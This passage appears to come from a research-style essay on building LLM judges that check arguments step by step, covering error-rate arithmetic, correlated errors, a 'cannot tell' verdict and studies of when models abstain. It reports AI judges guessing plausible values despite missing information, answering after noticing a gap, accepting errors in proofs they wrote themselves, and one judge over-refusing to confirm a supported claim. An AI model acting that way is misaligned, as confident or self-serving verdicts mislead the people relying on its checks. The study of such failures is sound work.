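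Dividing the first formula by the second gives (1 − r)/a, which is how many times more likely a sound argument is to pass than one with a single flaw. The ratio doesn't contain n, so although longer arguments pass less often, a pass is just as informative for them. In the invented test, the ratio is 0.95/0.20, or about 4.8, with selected passages and 0.96/0.32, or 3, with definitions alone. If half of the arguments are sound and the rest have one flaw, about 83% of those that pass are sound with selected passages and 75% with definitions alone. To make a pass stronger evidence that an argument is sound, a designer has to reduce false acceptances.

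One way to reject fewer sound arguments is to send every rejected step to a second judge and reject the step only if both judges do. If the judges' errors are independent, a false rejection rate of 5% falls to 0.25%, and a sound argument of 20 steps passes 95% of the time. But the second judge also accepts some flawed steps that the first rejected, so the false acceptance rate rises from 20% to 36%, and the ratio of the acceptance rate for sound steps to the rate for flawed ones drops from about 4.8 to 2.8.

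Small error rates also take a lot of data to measure precisely. If a judge rejects 8 of 200 sound steps, a 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 2% to 8%. A sound argument of 20 steps could then pass between 20% and 67% of the time. Measuring a rate of 4% to within one percentage point would take around 1,500 sound steps.

### When errors are not independent

Missing context breaks the assumption that false rejections are independent, because one missing definition can mislead the judge on many steps. Suppose arguments have 20 steps, a definition is missing in one argument out of ten, and the judge rejects half of the sound steps in those arguments and none in the others. The average false rejection rate is still 5%, but about 90% of sound arguments pass, rather than the 36% expected if rejections were independent. The designer can fix all the failures by supplying that definition.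 To check for this kind of problem, a designer can run some whole sound arguments through the judge and compare the share that pass with (1 − r)ⁿ, where r is the average false rejection rate and n is the number of steps. If far more pass than the formula predicts, the rejections are clustering, and a shared gap in the context is a likely cause.

Clustered errors are more dangerous when they are false acceptances. If an argument has two flawed steps and the judge misses each one independently 20% of the time, both get through 4% of the time. If both flaws depend on the same missing definition, a judge that misses one will probably miss the other, so both get through closer to 20% of the time. An argument about the well with ten flawed steps, each relying on a different reading measured as nitrogen, would still pass because the judge would make the same mistake ten times.

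Adding judges doesn't help if they are all missing the same definition. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* describes a rule for repeated checks on one claim, which weighs each passed check by how likely it was to pass a false claim. If that chance is at most 30% for each check, regardless of the earlier results, a false claim passes all three checks at most 2.7% of the time. But if all three judges read "12 is less than 50" without the unit, the second and third checks add no evidence.

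A judge from another developer isn't necessarily independent either. In the tests by Pavlíček and colleagues, a Qwen model and a Gemma model of similar size both got 124 claims wrong and gave the same wrong verdict on 115 of them. Both judges had all the evidence, so missing context didn't cause these errors. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) warns of the same problem in AI-assisted economic theory, where a false lemma would pass unnoticed if the proposer and the verifier both treated it as true.

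### "Cannot tell from this"

If a judge can only accept or reject, a gap in the context turns into one error or the other. A third verdict, "cannot tell from this", reports the gap instead. It is the right verdict when different ways of filling the gap would make the step sound or flawed, and the wrong one when the step comes out the same either way. A similar distinction appears in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), which describes a system that drafts rulings for Poland's National Board of Appeal. It marks an allegation as undecidable if the case description lacks the necessary facts, which would normally lead to a request for more material. An unfounded allegation is one that the board dismisses. (*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* has a comparable verdict, OPEN.)

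The third verdict, "cannot tell", can make long, sound arguments much more likely to pass. Suppose a judge wrongly rejects 5% of sound steps, but with the third verdict it rejects only 1% and answers "cannot tell" for the other 4%. A sound argument of 20 steps then has an 82% chance of avoiding rejection and leads to an average of 0.8 requests for more context. This assumes that the judge reaches the right verdict once it has the context it requested.

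To test the third verdict, the designer needs steps for which it is correct. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) made some of the unanswerable questions in *AbstentionBench* by deleting everything before the final question from answerable ones. The designer can likewise delete a single definition from a step's context, check that the step's soundness depends on it, and see whether the judge returns the third verdict. Crashes and unreadable replies need a separate category. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) never counts them as abstentions, because doing so would make an unreliable system look cautious.

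### Whether models abstain or guess

Models use the third verdict less often than they should. Watanabe and colleagues gave eight models descriptions of patients and asked whether each patient met a criterion, with "unable to determine" as the third verdict. They tested each model only on scores that it had explained correctly. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts for four of the models when some items were missing. The cautious prompt told the model to reason step by step and to choose "unable to determine" when uncertain.

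| Model | Remaining items enough, plain prompt | Remaining items enough, cautious prompt | Not enough, plain prompt | Not enough, cautious prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 85 | 85 | 11 | 57 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100 | 100 | 43 | 67 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 93 | 93 | 57 | 77 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 81 | 62 | 64 | 86 |

With complete information, the same models were nearly always right. When items were missing, their most common mistake was to assume a plausible value. This accounted for 102 of 125 errors across the eight models with a step-by-step prompt. A step judge makes the same mistake if it assumes that the laboratory measured the whole ion.

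The set had only 94 cases, and these models are no longer the latest. Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, tested four newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on factual claims and let them answer "not enough information". On 35 real claims with insufficient evidence, they still chose "supported" or "refuted" 9% to 29% of the time. On a second, artificial set, they did so 38% to 48% of the time. Xu switched off or minimised the models' reasoning, so they might do better if allowed to reason more.

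More reasoning doesn't always help, however. Kirichenko and colleagues found that two models with special training in reasoning abstained 24% less often on average than their ordinary counterparts, and that larger models were hardly better at abstaining than small ones. Some failures arise after a model has noticed that information is missing. In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026), one model, a version of Qwen3, recognised in its reasoning that something was missing in 53% of the questions with missing information, but declined to answer only 21% of them.

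Partial context may mislead a judge more than no context, because it is harder to notice that one line is missing than that everything is. Joren and colleagues report that Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to answer 84% of questions when it had no documents and 52% when it had some. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the figure fell from 100% to 19%. Part of the drop is legitimate, because the documents often contained the answer, but the models also gave many wrong answers when the documents were insufficient. When Pavlíček and colleagues replaced all the relevant evidence with passages written for other claims, their two judges decided only 43 and 21 of the 300 claims.

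However, even irrelevant passages can mislead a weak judge. For example, one claim was that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals. In a procedure with several roles, a small model accepted an unrelated passage's mention of a prank website called React 365 as evidence against the claim.

Detailed instructions made judges in Xu's tests less likely to pick a side when the evidence conflicted. Judges picked a side on 59% to 64% of such claims when the prompt only named the labels, and on 21% to 48% when it explained in detail when to use the label "conflicting". A step judge's instructions should therefore describe the third verdict and give examples. A prompt in *Verification Behavior Across Five Qwen2.5-Instruct Checkpoints* (2026) tells the model to say that the information is insufficient, list what is missing, request it, and withhold judgement until it arrives.

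The judge can also decide whether the context is sufficient before it considers the step. Telling Qwen3 to check first for missing information raised its abstention rate from 21% to 66%, and Gu and colleagues reached 72% by training it to commit to a decision on sufficiency before solving anything. However, the training also lowered the share of answerable questions it got right from 97.5% to 93.4%. A separate model could also make this decision. In Joren and colleagues' test on 115 examples, Gemini 1.5 Pro recognised whether the context was sufficient with 93% accuracy, though it would probably do worse on the nitrate unit.

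A test of whether a judge knows when to abstain needs steps with enough context as well as steps with missing context. If every step lacked context, the judge that abstained most would score best, even if it couldn't tell the two kinds of step apart. The cautious prompt made Llama 4 Maverick abstain more often both when it should and when it shouldn't. The larger of Pavlíček and colleagues' judges guessed less than the smaller one when the evidence was removed, but it was also right on fewer claims when the evidence was there (156 against 186). For example, it declined to confirm that two named men got eight months in jail for throwing bacon at a mosque, because the passage that reported the sentence left out their names. Pavlíček and colleagues conclude that their models simply differed in how often they decided.

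### Answering a request for context

When a judge answers "cannot tell", it should name the missing item as a question, such as "which unit does the laboratory use?" If it names several, the designer can start with those whose possible answers would change the verdict and, among these, with the one that reveals least about the conclusion. This is usually the source of a figure or a missing premise, followed by a unit or definition, then an earlier passage. The original question comes after these and the purpose of the step last, since both help a judge guess the conclusion. The designer can add one item at a time, because four items in a group of five may only distract the judge.

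Requests can also reveal the conclusion. A judge that may ask anything can ask what the argument is for, and if the arguer answers, the choice of answer may give it away. Even a refusal is informative if the arguer refuses only when a request comes close to the conclusion. Several rules reduce the risk:

- Someone who doesn't know the conclusion answers the requests, by quoting the source where possible.
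- The judge chooses from a fixed list of kinds of item, which is the same for every step. The list leaves out the purpose of the argument, so a refusal to discuss it carries no information.
- Each step gets at most two or three requests.
- A fresh judge receives the enlarged context and doesn't see the earlier exchange.
- The designer repeats the leak test on the enlarged context.

If the missing item would reveal the conclusion, the step can stay marked "cannot tell" or go to a judge who already knows the conclusion, with a note recording the change of judge.

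An unresolved step affects every step that depends on it. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) gives an intermediate claim the weakest status among its own verdict and those of the claims it depends on. From weakest to strongest, the statuses are refuted, unverified, partly verified and verified. So if the judge cannot tell whether the sample was within the limit, a later step that uses that claim can be at best unverified, even if its own inference is valid.

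### Signs of too little and too much context

Once the judge is at work on real arguments, nobody knows the right verdicts, so the designer has to watch for indirect signs. These suggest that the judge sees too little:

- Its rejections cite undefined terms or figures without a source.
- It objects to a convention. In an example from *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), a model expected a definition in terms of open intervals and rejected a proof that used closed ones, although the two are equivalent.
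- Judges disagree widely about the same step, as they often did in Ought's data, perhaps because each fills the gap differently. A majority vote can hide this. Of 27 wrong verdicts that Xu examined from a panel of three, 13 came from two judges outvoting a third who had declined to pick a side.
- Its explanation relies on a fact that appears nowhere in the context. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) describes how Claude Opus 4.6 accepted a definition with an essential part removed, after supplying that part in its own reasoning.

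Other signs suggest that it sees too much:

- It accepts nearly everything, including flaws that the designer has slipped in among the real steps. This can also be plain leniency, since approving a step takes no evidence, as *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) points out. If the judge catches the same flaws with less context, the context is to blame.
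- Its verdicts follow the conclusion, so that the same step passes in an argument for waiting and fails in an argument for approval.
- It defends a step by appealing to the arguer's overall plan. The developers of *QED* (2026), a system that writes mathematical proofs, found that a model which checked a proof in the same session in which it had written it tended to accept its own errors. Separate sessions removed the shared context, but the model still missed subtle flaws in its own proofs, so less context is not always the cure.
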